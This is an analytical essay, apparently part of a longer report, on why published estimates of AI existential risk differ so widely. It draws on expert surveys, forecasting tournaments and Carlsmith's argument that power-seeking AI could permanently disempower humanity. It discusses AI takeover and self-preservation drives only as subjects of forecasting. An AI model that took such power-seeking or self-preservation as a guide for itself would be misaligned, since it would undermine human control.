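The largest body of evidence on wording comes from AI Impacts, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *FAQ* notes that the same person led all four surveys, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical from one survey to the next.

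*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) is the main paper on an October 2023 survey in which 2,778 researchers took part. It reports three versions of the question about extinction, each put to different respondents. All three are about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What the 2023 question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
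|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | about 660 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing this outcome | about 660 | 10% | 19.4% |

The change in wording doubled the median from the first row to the last, but the last should not be higher. If people lose control of an advanced AI system and it destroys humanity, then an AI advance has caused human extinction, so the narrower event can't be more likely. Different people answered each version, so no single researcher contradicted themselves. Perhaps the question about control made respondents think of a route to disaster that those who answered the general question hadn't considered.

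The survey also asked how good or bad the long-run effects of AI would be if machines came to outperform humans at every task. About 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" result, such as human extinction. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that this share ranged from 37.8% to 51.4% across the survey's questions about outcomes this bad. Whether a journalist could report that a majority of researchers see at least a 10% risk therefore depends on which question the journalist cites.

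AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general extinction question was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

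Opinion may have changed less than the doubled median suggests. With all three versions combined (1,489 answers), 51% of the researchers gave at least 10%. Forecasters like round numbers, so many probably answered exactly 5% or exactly 10%. When the halfway point falls between those two groups, a few answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean is a better guide here, and it rose by about two percentage points.

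Wording had a much larger effect on the researchers' predictions of when AI would arrive. In the 2024 survey, they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but gave full automation of every occupation a 50% chance only by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the gap in the 2023 survey at more than 69 years. The two events differ, since people might keep some jobs that machines could do better, but Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large.

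Researchers can also misstate the question when they report the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute once wrote that its LEAP panel gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. A critic called titotal pointed out that the Institute had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most closely matched the rapid scenario. A panelist who expected the panel to be divided could answer 23% without thinking that rapid progress had a 23% chance of happening. *Introducing LEAP* records that the Institute has since corrected its report.

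### Nuclear estimates under different definitions

Nuclear war estimates have the same problem, but people who study nuclear war usually say what they are estimating. The 2024 survey of nuclear experts by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network set its threshold at 10 million deaths, far below the tournament's threshold of a tenth of humanity. The experts' median estimate of annual risk was about twice as high for the lower threshold. The superforecasters' estimates were slightly lower for it, so the two studies differed in more than their definitions.

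More extreme definitions make a much larger difference. The annual risk of any nuclear attack in Senator Lugar's 2005 poll is about 1,700 times the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war implied by the tournament's median. If people estimated "P(nuclear)" without agreeing whether it meant one bomb or the end of humanity, public estimates of nuclear risk would probably vary as much as those for AI.

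This is the best argument for the view that vague questions cause the spread in AI estimates. If that view is right, people who compare AI and nuclear estimates are mistaking a difference in how well the questions are defined for a difference in how well anyone understands the risks.

### When everyone gets the same question

Vagueness is probably not the main cause of the spread, because forecasts for AI varied widely in the 2022 tournament even though all participants had the same definition of extinction and the same deadline, 2100. The odds at the 95th percentile were about 625,000 times those at the 5th, a wider gap than the one between the public figures of 0.01% and 90%.

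The tournament had no comparison group with a vague question, so it doesn't show whether precise wording narrowed the spread. Participants also gave tiny probabilities that people rarely give in interviews. But a very large spread remained even though the question fixed the outcome and the date. The nuclear question had the same outcome and date, and its spread was about 70 times narrower.

A defender of the vagueness view could reply that participants still had different ideas of what counts as extinction caused by AI. We can check this with the tournament's question about extinction from any cause, which didn't require participants to decide what caused it. The spread on that question was only an eighth of the spread for AI, but part of the difference is unrelated to vagueness. Someone who thinks AI is almost harmless still has to include the risks from nuclear war and pandemics, which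 raises the lowest answers.

Different beliefs about whether anyone will build advanced AI don't explain the lowest forecasts either. The 5th percentile forecast for AI was about 0.9 in a million. Someone with that forecast who thought advanced AI would have a 10% chance of causing extinction would have to put the chance of anyone building it by 2100 at about 1 in 110,000. Few people are that confident about any technology, and those who were would be disagreeing about the future, not about what the question means. Deferring to others doesn't produce such forecasts, because it pulls people towards the middle of the group.

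In the AI Impacts surveys, too, estimates varied far more between researchers than the average estimate did between versions of the question. In 2023, changing the wording moved the mean by at most five percentage points. In 2024, with the three versions combined, about half of the researchers gave less than 10% and about a quarter gave at least 25%. Reviewers of a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith also reached very different estimates, although they all estimated the same series of steps towards an AI catastrophe.

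Estimates also depend on who is asked. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked people attending a Harvard talk on the dangers of superintelligence almost the same question as AI Impacts had asked researchers (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Before the talk, the mean of 89 answers was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in 2023. The Harvard version asked people to assume that AI companies could continue largely without outside interference, which may have raised the answers. Kestin and Soares also note that the audience had chosen to attend and that AI had advanced since 2023. The data can't separate these effects, so the whole difference shouldn't be attributed to the added assumption.

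In the adversarial collaboration, the gap between the concerned participants and the sceptics was narrower when the question covered the next thousand years instead of this century. That fits King's point that some arguments about P(doom) are really about timing. But both sides had the same deadline in each question, so they weren't misunderstanding each other when they disagreed about this century.

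### How much vagueness can explain

We can estimate the effect of vagueness by comparing the answers of people who have answered more than one version of the question, because their basic view of AI stays roughly the same while the question changes. Hubinger hasn't published a second estimate, so the last row of the table is calculated from his minimum figure, assuming constant risk.

| | Lower figure | Higher figure | Factor in odds |
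|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, by outcome | 11% (takeover that kills most people) | 46% (irreversibly damaged future) | 7 |
| Christiano, by condition | 15% (realistic efforts to prevent takeover) | 50% (no effort) | 6 |
| Hinton, by deference | 10–20% (allowing for colleagues' views) | above 50% (his own view) | at least 4–9 |
| Aaronson, by definition of doom | 5% | 50% | 19 |
| Hubinger's minimum, by deadline | 10% (by 2036) | 54% (by 2100) | 11 |

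Each change of question multiplies the odds by between 4 and 19. The odds at 90% are about 90,000 times the odds at 0.01%, which is 4.95 factors of ten, and one change of question covers 0.6 to 1.3 of those. Vague questions don't explain all of the variation. Christiano has written that his answer to a single question might be 33% one day and 66% another, which changes the odds by a factor of about four.

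Without Aaronson, whose two figures overlap with Christiano's outcomes, the other four factors multiply to roughly 1,700 to 3,800. That would cover about two-thirds of the public range on the log-odds scale, but only if everyone with a high estimate were answering the most generous version of the question (any permanently bad future, a distant deadline, no efforts at prevention, no deference) and everyone with a low estimate were answering the strictest.

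The estimates don't follow that pattern. Yudkowsky's estimate of above 95% is for everyone dying, the strictest outcome, and Marcus Williams's 70% has a deadline of only three years. LeCun's estimate, at the low end, is also for extinction. Yudkowsky's forecast does assume that laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods. Removing that assumption might lower his number considerably, but wouldn't bring it anywhere near 0.01%.

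If, more realistically, one or two of these ambiguities affect a typical comparison, vagueness explains perhaps a fifth to two-fifths of the public range in log-odds. It explains more in percentage points, because each row of the table covers 30 to 45 of the 90 points between the extremes. These shares are rough because they come from a handful of people who happened to answer several versions of the question.

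This view best explains the estimates in the middle of the public list. Amodei, Bengio, Hinton, Christiano and Irving have all given figures between 10% and 50%, and changing only the outcome, deadline or condition in the question is enough to produce a gap that large. They may hardly disagree. But the tournament participants were answering the same question, so those who gave less than one in a million did disagree with those who gave more than a third.

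## The view that AI lacks the data that anchor other risks

Whatever the true chance of extinction from AI, at least some participants in the 2022 tournament were wrong about it by a factor of hundreds. Perhaps these are the ordinary errors forecasters make about every rare disaster, because they can't look up or measure the chance of one. For nuclear war and pandemics, they can use the historical record to correct the worst errors, but a forecast about AI can be wrong by a factor of thousands without any known fact contradicting it. If this explanation is right, people should agree more closely wherever the data are better, both about other risks and about the separate parts of the AI question.

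### Guesses without limits

*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, a blogger critical of such forecasts, compares making them to guessing the population of Tanzania. Even someone with no idea of the answer knows that the largest countries have about a billion people and that Tanzania isn't a microstate. The answer must therefore lie between about ten thousand and a billion, a range of five orders of magnitude. The probability of human extinction can't be narrowed down in this way. It could be close to 1, or so small that it would have too many zeros after the decimal point to write out.

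People also disagree about how to estimate a probability when they know little about the subject. titotal imagines a man called Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes. When a friend asks him how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, Ed says 5%, because a lower number would seem overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower. Somebody else with no information about Yellowstone might reason that such eruptions are extremely rare and say one in a million, which is 50,000 times lower than Ed's answer.

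Other biases can raise or lower people's estimates. Films about killer robots can make an AI disaster easy to imagine, and researchers who have spent their careers on a risk have a motive to think it large. People who expect the future to resemble the present will probably underestimate the danger from AI.

Deference can make the spread of estimates too narrow. If a well-known thinker puts a new risk at 5%, colleagues may settle near 5% because they don't feel expert enough to disagree. Agreement about a risk is therefore only weak evidence that anyone understands it, and titotal thinks we might have expected survey answers to vary even more than they do.

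### Where the data run out

To estimate the chance of extinction from any source, a forecaster has to consider whether the danger exists yet, how often it leads to a disaster, how many people the disaster kills, and whether anyone is left. The available evidence looks like this:

| | Nuclear war | Pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the danger exist? | Yes, about 12,000 warheads | Yes for natural pathogens, partly for engineered ones | Not yet, if it requires AI that could overpower humanity |
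| How often does disaster strike? | Two bombs in 1945, none in war since, and several false alarms | Centuries of recorded epidemics | No past case |
| How many people die? | Climate and crop models | Death tolls of past epidemics | No past case |
| Does anyone survive? | No past case | No past case | No past case |

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the chance had been 5% every year, the probability of going 81 years without nuclear use would have been only about 1.6%, so an estimate much above 5% a year is hard to defend. Near misses make a tiny estimate hard to defend too. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. This evidence is less clear-cut, because one forecaster may attribute the outcome to luck and another to safeguards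 that worked.

Forecasters can base the death toll of a nuclear war on a *Nature Food* study by Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), who modelled the climate, harvests and fisheries after six possible wars. Fires would send 5 to 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight. Xia and colleagues estimated that the resulting famine could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Other modellers dispute how much soot would rise that high. But even the worst of the six wars leaves over a billion people alive, more than 200,000 times the 5,000 in the tournament's definition of extinction, and the study gives forecasters no basis for estimating whether the population would fall that far.

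The record of epidemics is longer. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, analysed four centuries of outbreaks and measured each by its duration and its deaths relative to world population. They found that the probability of an epidemic falls only slowly as its intensity rises, and estimated a person's chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in their lifetime at about 38%. These data also include nothing close to extinction, since even the 1918 influenza left at least 94% of humanity alive, and they don't cover engineered pathogens.

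In the tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about extinction from an engineered pathogen than about a natural pathogen killing a tenth of humanity. We would expect this if data produce agreement, though only seven experts answered.

titotal shows how little a good record can tell us about extinction by extrapolating from terrorist attacks. Researchers had collected more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by the same factor. Extending that line until it reaches the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years.

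titotal advises against taking this number seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation adds another seven. If the line curved downwards very slightly, the result would be a thousand times lower or less. The slope wasn't constant, either, and the exponent that describes it varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Each unit of the exponent is worth one order of magnitude in probability for every order of magnitude in deaths, so over the last seven the difference between 1.5 and 3 changes the answer by a factor of more than ten billion.

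A similar count of deaths caused by AI would be even less useful. There are too few deaths to establish a trend, and they come from existing systems, while the forecasts concern systems nobody has built. We can also learn little from the years without an AI takeover, because the systems in the forecasts did not exist in those years.

Forecasters do have data on AI progress, but they disagree about what it implies. In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo summarizes his discussion with Carlsmith about how language models improve when trained with more computing power. According to his summary, both expected the trend to continue for at least a few more orders of magnitude. Yet Carlsmith gave a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo 50%, that by 2030 it would be possible to build AI that can plan strategically and outperform the best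 humans at tasks that confer power. They disagreed about whether a model that predicted text as well as a human, and beat humans at multiple-choice tests, would have those abilities.

### How multiplied guesses spread out

A forecaster with no past cases to count often breaks the disaster into steps, guesses the probability of each one given the steps before it, and multiplies. Small disagreements about each step then grow. If a disaster requires six steps, someone who gives each step a 40% chance gets a total probability of about 0.4%, while someone who gives each an 80% chance gets about 26%.

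| Steps completed | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% | 2 |
| 2 | 16% | 64% | 4 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 51% | 8 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 41% | 16 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 33% | 32 |
| 6 | 0.41% | 26% | 64 |

The two people never differ by more than a factor of two on any step, but the second person's estimate of the whole disaster is 64 times the first's. If historical data led them to agree on the first three steps, the ratio would fall to 8. A forecast of extinction from nuclear war also involves several steps, but the historical record constrains estimates of the early ones.

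The ratio grows this quickly only because the second person gives the higher estimate at every step. If people who are optimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the next, many of the differences cancel. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of six unrelated quantities with equal spread varies only √6, or about 2.4, times as much as one of them. In a group whose 95th percentile for every step is four times its 5th, for instance 80% and 20%, the 95th percentile of the final estimates is about 4^√6, or roughly 30, times the 5th if the answers to different steps are unrelated. If people rank in the same order at every step, the ratio is 4^6, or 4,096.

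titotal points out that multiplying many values with independent errors tends to produce a lognormal distribution, one in which the logarithms follow a bell curve and the values themselves can cover many orders of magnitude. Given enough steps, a wide spread is therefore no surprise. But moderate disagreement about six steps doesn't produce a spread as wide as the tournament's, where the 95th percentile for AI was about 393,000 times the 5th. Even if the same people were always highest, they would have to differ from the lowest by a factor of 8.6 at every step, such as 86% against 10%.

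### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 such systems could lead to an existential catastrophe, which he loosely defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation.

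The argument has six premises, and Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to assign their own probabilities to them. The table includes three of these reviewers: Kokotajlo, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel and the philosopher David Thorstad. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports the medians in the last column, which come from superforecasters recruited by the company Good Judgment. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

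| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such AI at a feasible cost | 65% | 77% | 30% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 75% | 15% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
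| 5. Nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 95% | 30% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 44% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall estimate | 5% | 65% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Carlsmith acknowledged that his own estimate was unstable. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022, about a year after publishing the report, he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He could thus use the same argument and reach answers that differed by a factor of ten or more, and he had no data to anchor them. This is good evidence that part of the spread between people is also estimation error.

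The twelve reviewers' estimates ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002% (about 1 in 4.5 million before rounding) to more than 77% from Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author. Ten of the twelve gave at least 0.4%, and the highest of those ten estimates was about 190 times the lowest. The other two reviewers were Thorstad and an anonymous computer scientist, who gave less than 0.001% but may have misread at least one premise.

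Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's estimates differ as the example of multiplied guesses would lead us to expect. Kokotajlo gives a higher probability for each of the six premises, though never more than five times Garfinkel's, and the product of the six is about 108 times as large.

Thorstad's estimate is low for a different reason. Carlsmith's product is about 233,000 times Thorstad's, mostly because they disagree on two premises. They differ by a factor of 400 on the third premise, about the difficulty of building safe systems, and by a factor of 80 on the fifth, about permanent loss of human power. Together these account for a factor of 32,000, and the other four premises for a factor of only about seven. Thorstad is slightly more confident than Carlsmith that people will be able to build the systems, and that humanity's loss of power to them would be a catastrophe.

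In his review, Thorstad asked for a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the leading defences of this claim and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the wider argument. Treating his low estimate as random error would therefore be misleading, because it reflects a considered rejection of part of that argument.

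The lack of data still matters because it leaves people to judge for themselves how likely an unproven claim is. If nobody has shown that advanced AI would tend to seek power, one person may start near 50% and another near zero. Observing such systems might settle the question, but nobody can do that yet.

If missing data cause disagreement, the premises with the least evidence should be the most disputed. The superforecasters' answers support this. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, so they were more worried than he was about the technology. Their probabilities for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. Those later premises mostly concern how the world would cope with dangerous AI, for which there are no past cases. The sixth premise is an exception. Carlsmith regards it as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics,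 so better data might not settle the difference between his 95% and their 40%.

The other reviewers' answers fit this view less well. Nine of them, leaving out Thorstad, Soares and the anonymous computer scientist, gave separate and unambiguous answers to at least the first five premises. Their answers to the first premise ranged from 10% to 90%, a factor of nine, compared with a factor of about five for the third and fifth. Yet the first premise is about AI progress, and researchers have far more data on that than on whether humanity would lose power for good. Nine people is a small sample, but their answers don't suggest that having more data leads people to agree.

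### Whether multiplying makes the result too low

Critics of estimates like Carlsmith's warn of a multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into many steps and reaches a low number largely because there are so many of them. The multiplication itself is valid if each probability takes the earlier steps as given. For two steps,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

It is hard to imagine that A has really happened and revise one's view of B accordingly. In the extreme case, where six steps each have a 50% chance but always succeed or fail together, the probability that all six succeed is 50%. Treating them as independent would give 1.6%.

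titotal recalls a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate had been far too low. A single surprising result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who wins the early stages has shown strengths that also help in the later ones, and equal 50% chances leave this out.

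A similar problem could affect the AI estimates. If companies had already released AI systems that did a trillion dollars of damage, this would suggest that the systems were very capable and that governments had failed to control them. Both would make a permanent loss of human power more likely. People may also hesitate to give any premise a probability close to 100%. A commenter on the *Reviews* notes that adding ten harmless premises at 99% each would reduce an estimate by about a tenth. Carlsmith also points out that AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound.

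Three of the estimates allow a rough check, and in all three the direct judgement is higher than the product. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall, partly to allow for this fallacy. Garfinkel was surprised that his product was only 0.4% and wrote that he would have predicted "closer to a couple percent". The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, while their median for the whole argument was 1%, although a product of medians needn't equal the median of the individual forecasters' products.

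The direct judgements are about 1.5 to 5 times as high. A correction of that size matters for estimating the level of risk, but it is tiny compared with a spread of several hundred thousand times. The correction may also be too large, because people who judge the whole disaster at once can overlook how many things have to happen. Carlsmith warns that an argument with very few premises can hide this number.

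### Percentages and odds

The format of the answer can matter even more than the method. The tournament report, in a passage that titotal quotes, describes a survey of 912 college graduates whose median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and filled in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, and suspects both that percentages push answers up and that odds push them down. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. Commenting in a personal capacity on the Forecasting Research Institute's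 announcement, an employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament participants, because most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a thousandfold effect would transform the estimates. Before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had recommended training forecasters on probabilities below 1%. The test is strong evidence that estimates of extinction risk can be unstable, but it gives no reason to expect a wider spread for AI, because the AI median fell by a factor of 600,000 and the median for all extinction by 750,000.

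### The counterexample of natural risks

If data keep estimates close together, estimates of the risk from natural disasters should agree most. Geologists can date past eruptions, and astronomers can count asteroids and craters. Ord has put the chance that an asteroid causes human extinction at about one in a million, according to 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023). Our species has also survived every eruption and impact for about 300,000 years, which is further evidence about the risk.

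Yet the tournament forecasts for extinction from natural causes had more than ten times the spread of those for nuclear war. They were also more spread out at the upper end than the AI forecasts. In Grilo's figures, the 95th percentile of annual risk from natural causes is about 200 times the median, compared with roughly 40 times for both AI and nuclear war.

Many of the high forecasts of extinction from natural causes conflict with readily available evidence. About one in twenty participants gave at least a 1% chance of such an extinction by 2100, or about 1 in 7,750 a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving for 300,000 years would be less than one in a million billion. Our survival record may be biased, since nobody would be here to study it if humanity had died out, but a typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which also suggests a low rate. The median forecast, about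 1 in 1.6 million a year, fits this evidence well.

A defender of the missing-data view could reply that the record is better evidence of how often disasters strike than of whether anyone would survive one today. titotal makes this point about asteroids, where we can estimate the chance of an impact but can't reliably estimate whether humanity would deflect the asteroid. This might explain some of the very low forecasts, but it can't explain the very high ones, because people survived the same hazards for hundreds of thousands of years without telescopes or rockets.

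A better defence is that tiny probabilities may themselves cause a wide spread, so natural risks could have good data and still produce scattered forecasts. The median forecast for natural causes was only 0.005%, and people have little practice in telling 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million. Nuclear forecasts clustered around 1 in 1,000, which is easier to think about. But the median for AI was 1%, ten times that for nuclear war, so tiny probabilities can't be why the AI forecasts vary so much.

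Forecasters' close agreement about nuclear war may not come from data either. Ord's book had put the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1% over a century, and the tournament's median forecast for extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was also 0.1%. Some participants may have started from his number. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ord had also published a 10% estimate for AI, and the AI forecasts didn't cluster around it.

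## The view that there are two camps

The tournament's AI forecasts might cluster around two numbers rather than one. If most forecasters belong to either a worried camp or an unworried one, the huge ratio between the 95th and 5th percentiles mainly measures the distance between the camps, and forecasters within each camp may agree quite well.

This view makes two claims. The first is that estimates have two peaks, one low and one high, with few in between. The second is that people hold one of two opposed pictures of advanced AI. Either could be true without the other. People who hold opposed pictures with varying confidence could give a smooth range of estimates, while the estimates of people who share a picture could have two peaks if only half of them expected advanced AI this century.

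### How one group can look like two

Charts of AI estimates usually show percentages, which can form two peaks even when a group has no camps. If many small influences added up to each person's view, people's log-odds would follow a bell curve, which has one peak. Multiplying the odds by 2.7 takes someone from 50% to 73%, but takes someone at 95% only to 98%. The percentage scale therefore crowds people together near 0% and 100%, even if they are thinly spread on the log-odds scale, and this can create a peak near each end.

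The table shows, for three invented bell curves, the share of people who would fall in each fifth of the percentage scale. Each curve's width is the factor by which one standard deviation multiplies the odds.

| Centre | Width | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 8% | 26% | 31% | 26% | 8% |
| 50% | 20 | 32% | 12% | 11% | 12% | 32% |
| 8% | 150 | 59% | 7% | 6% | 6% | 22% |

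Anyone who saw only the second or third row would probably conclude that the group had split.

The exact condition is easiest to derive with natural logarithms. Let x = ln(p/(1 − p)), and suppose that x follows a bell curve centred on 0, which corresponds to 50%, with variance σ². The density of the percentages is then proportional to

exp(−x²/(2σ²)) / (p(1 − p))

Dividing by p(1 − p) is what raises the ends. The peaks and dips of this density lie where its slope is zero, which happens when

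x = σ²(2p − 1)

One solution is always x = 0. Near it, 2p − 1 is roughly x/2, so the right-hand side rises with slope σ²/2. If σ² is 2 or less, the two sides are equal only there, and the only peak is at 50%. If σ² is greater than 2, the right-hand side starts out steeper than the left but levels off, because 2p − 1 can't exceed 1. The two sides are then equal at one more point in each direction, and the peak at 50% becomes a dip between two peaks.

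A variance of 2 is not large. One standard deviation then multiplies the odds by about four, so roughly a third of the group lies outside the range from 20% to 80%. A curve with a lower centre has to be wider before a second peak appears. For a centre of 1%, the median AI forecast in the tournament, the variance must exceed about 8.3. A single bell curve with the same distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles as the tournament's AI forecasts would have a variance of about 16.

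The answer ranges in a poll can add to the illusion of two camps. A range from 1% to 10% spans about a factor of ten in odds, whereas "below 1%" and "above 99%" each span unlimited factors of ten. When opinions vary widely, many people will choose the end ranges because those ranges cover more of the scale.

### What the tournament forecasts can tell us

The AI experts' forecasts show no sign of two peaks. On a logarithmic scale, 27 of the 29 were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. But 27 forecasts are too few to rule out a moderate dip. If we divided their range into six equal parts on that scale, each would contain four or five forecasts on average, and by chance alone one might easily contain only two and another seven.

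Combining the experts with the superforecasters probably wouldn't create two peaks either. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 of 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. The odds differ by a factor of eight, or 0.9 on the log₁₀ scale. Two bell curves of equal size and width merge into a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. For a bell curve, the tournament's overall spread would imply a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the centres would have to be about 3.5 apart, a factor of roughly 3,000 in odds.

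The low forecasts trail off much further than the high ones, so the combined forecasts don't form a bell curve. A mixture of different groups could produce this shape, but so could a single group whose sceptical members have very different ideas of what a tiny probability is.

A proper test would need several hundred people, chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on their opinions, to estimate the probability of the same outcome by the same deadline. They would write down their own numbers, including very small ones, instead of choosing from ranges. Researchers could then check whether two overlapping curves fit the log-odds clearly better than a single curve that is allowed to be lopsided. They would also have to account for zeros and round numbers. The AI Impacts surveys have more than enough respondents, but answers rounded to 5% or 10% could create false peaks.

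The choice of respondents matters more than the choice of statistical test. The Harvard audience, whose estimates were much higher than those of AI researchers, had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares report that 93% of the audience agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. A chart that combined such a self-selected audience with a sample of AI researchers could easily have two peaks, which would reflect how the respondents were recruited.

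### Two pictures of AI

The best-known evidence for two camps is a survey of 111 AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) concludes that experts fall into two clusters. Those who see AI as a "controllable tool" expect future systems to have no goals of their own, think people can switch off any that misbehave, and want artificial general intelligence sooner. The other cluster sees AI as an "uncontrollable agent", compares future AI to a new species, and expects it to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

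Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Only about ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship to which Field also belonged. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and these are the mean ratings for four of them:

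| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The safety researchers differ from the other two groups on the first two statements. But academics and people in industry, who made up more than four-fifths of the sample, average close to the midpoint on all four. The three groups hardly differ on self-preservation drives, which are central to the "agent" picture.

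Field's two worldviews are clusters of beliefs, formed by linking any two statements whose correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. People who agree with one "tool" statement therefore tend to agree with the others, but this doesn't show that people fall into two groups. The same correlations would appear if everyone lay somewhere along a line from relaxed to worried, with most people in the middle. A correlation of 0.25 is also weak, since one answer then accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. To look for groups of people, Field would have had to sort the respondents by their whole pattern of answers and test whether two types described them better than a continuous scale.

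The published percentages suggest that many respondents wouldn't fit either type. Before reading the survey's passage about AI, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both. They may think that the danger is real but that other people exaggerate it.

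The choice of statements may have strengthened the correlations too. Field took them from objections to AI safety that experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews, so most of them are different ways of measuring whether the respondent accepts the case for concern. Questions about how to share the benefits of AI, or about which companies to trust, might have split the same people differently.

Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. Field suggests that explaining the basic concepts better would help communicate the risk. But concern could instead lead to knowledge, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and people who find the first few arguments weak have little reason to continue.

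### What the two sides argue about

Public debates show more clearly what divides people who do disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which often covers science and technology. The models broke each argument into its conclusion and premises, then sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values.

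They found 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk, 106 pessimistic ones and only 16 neutral ones. When the models compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions by different speakers, they classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory. The share was 37% for AI's effects on jobs and 26% for its effects on human relationships.

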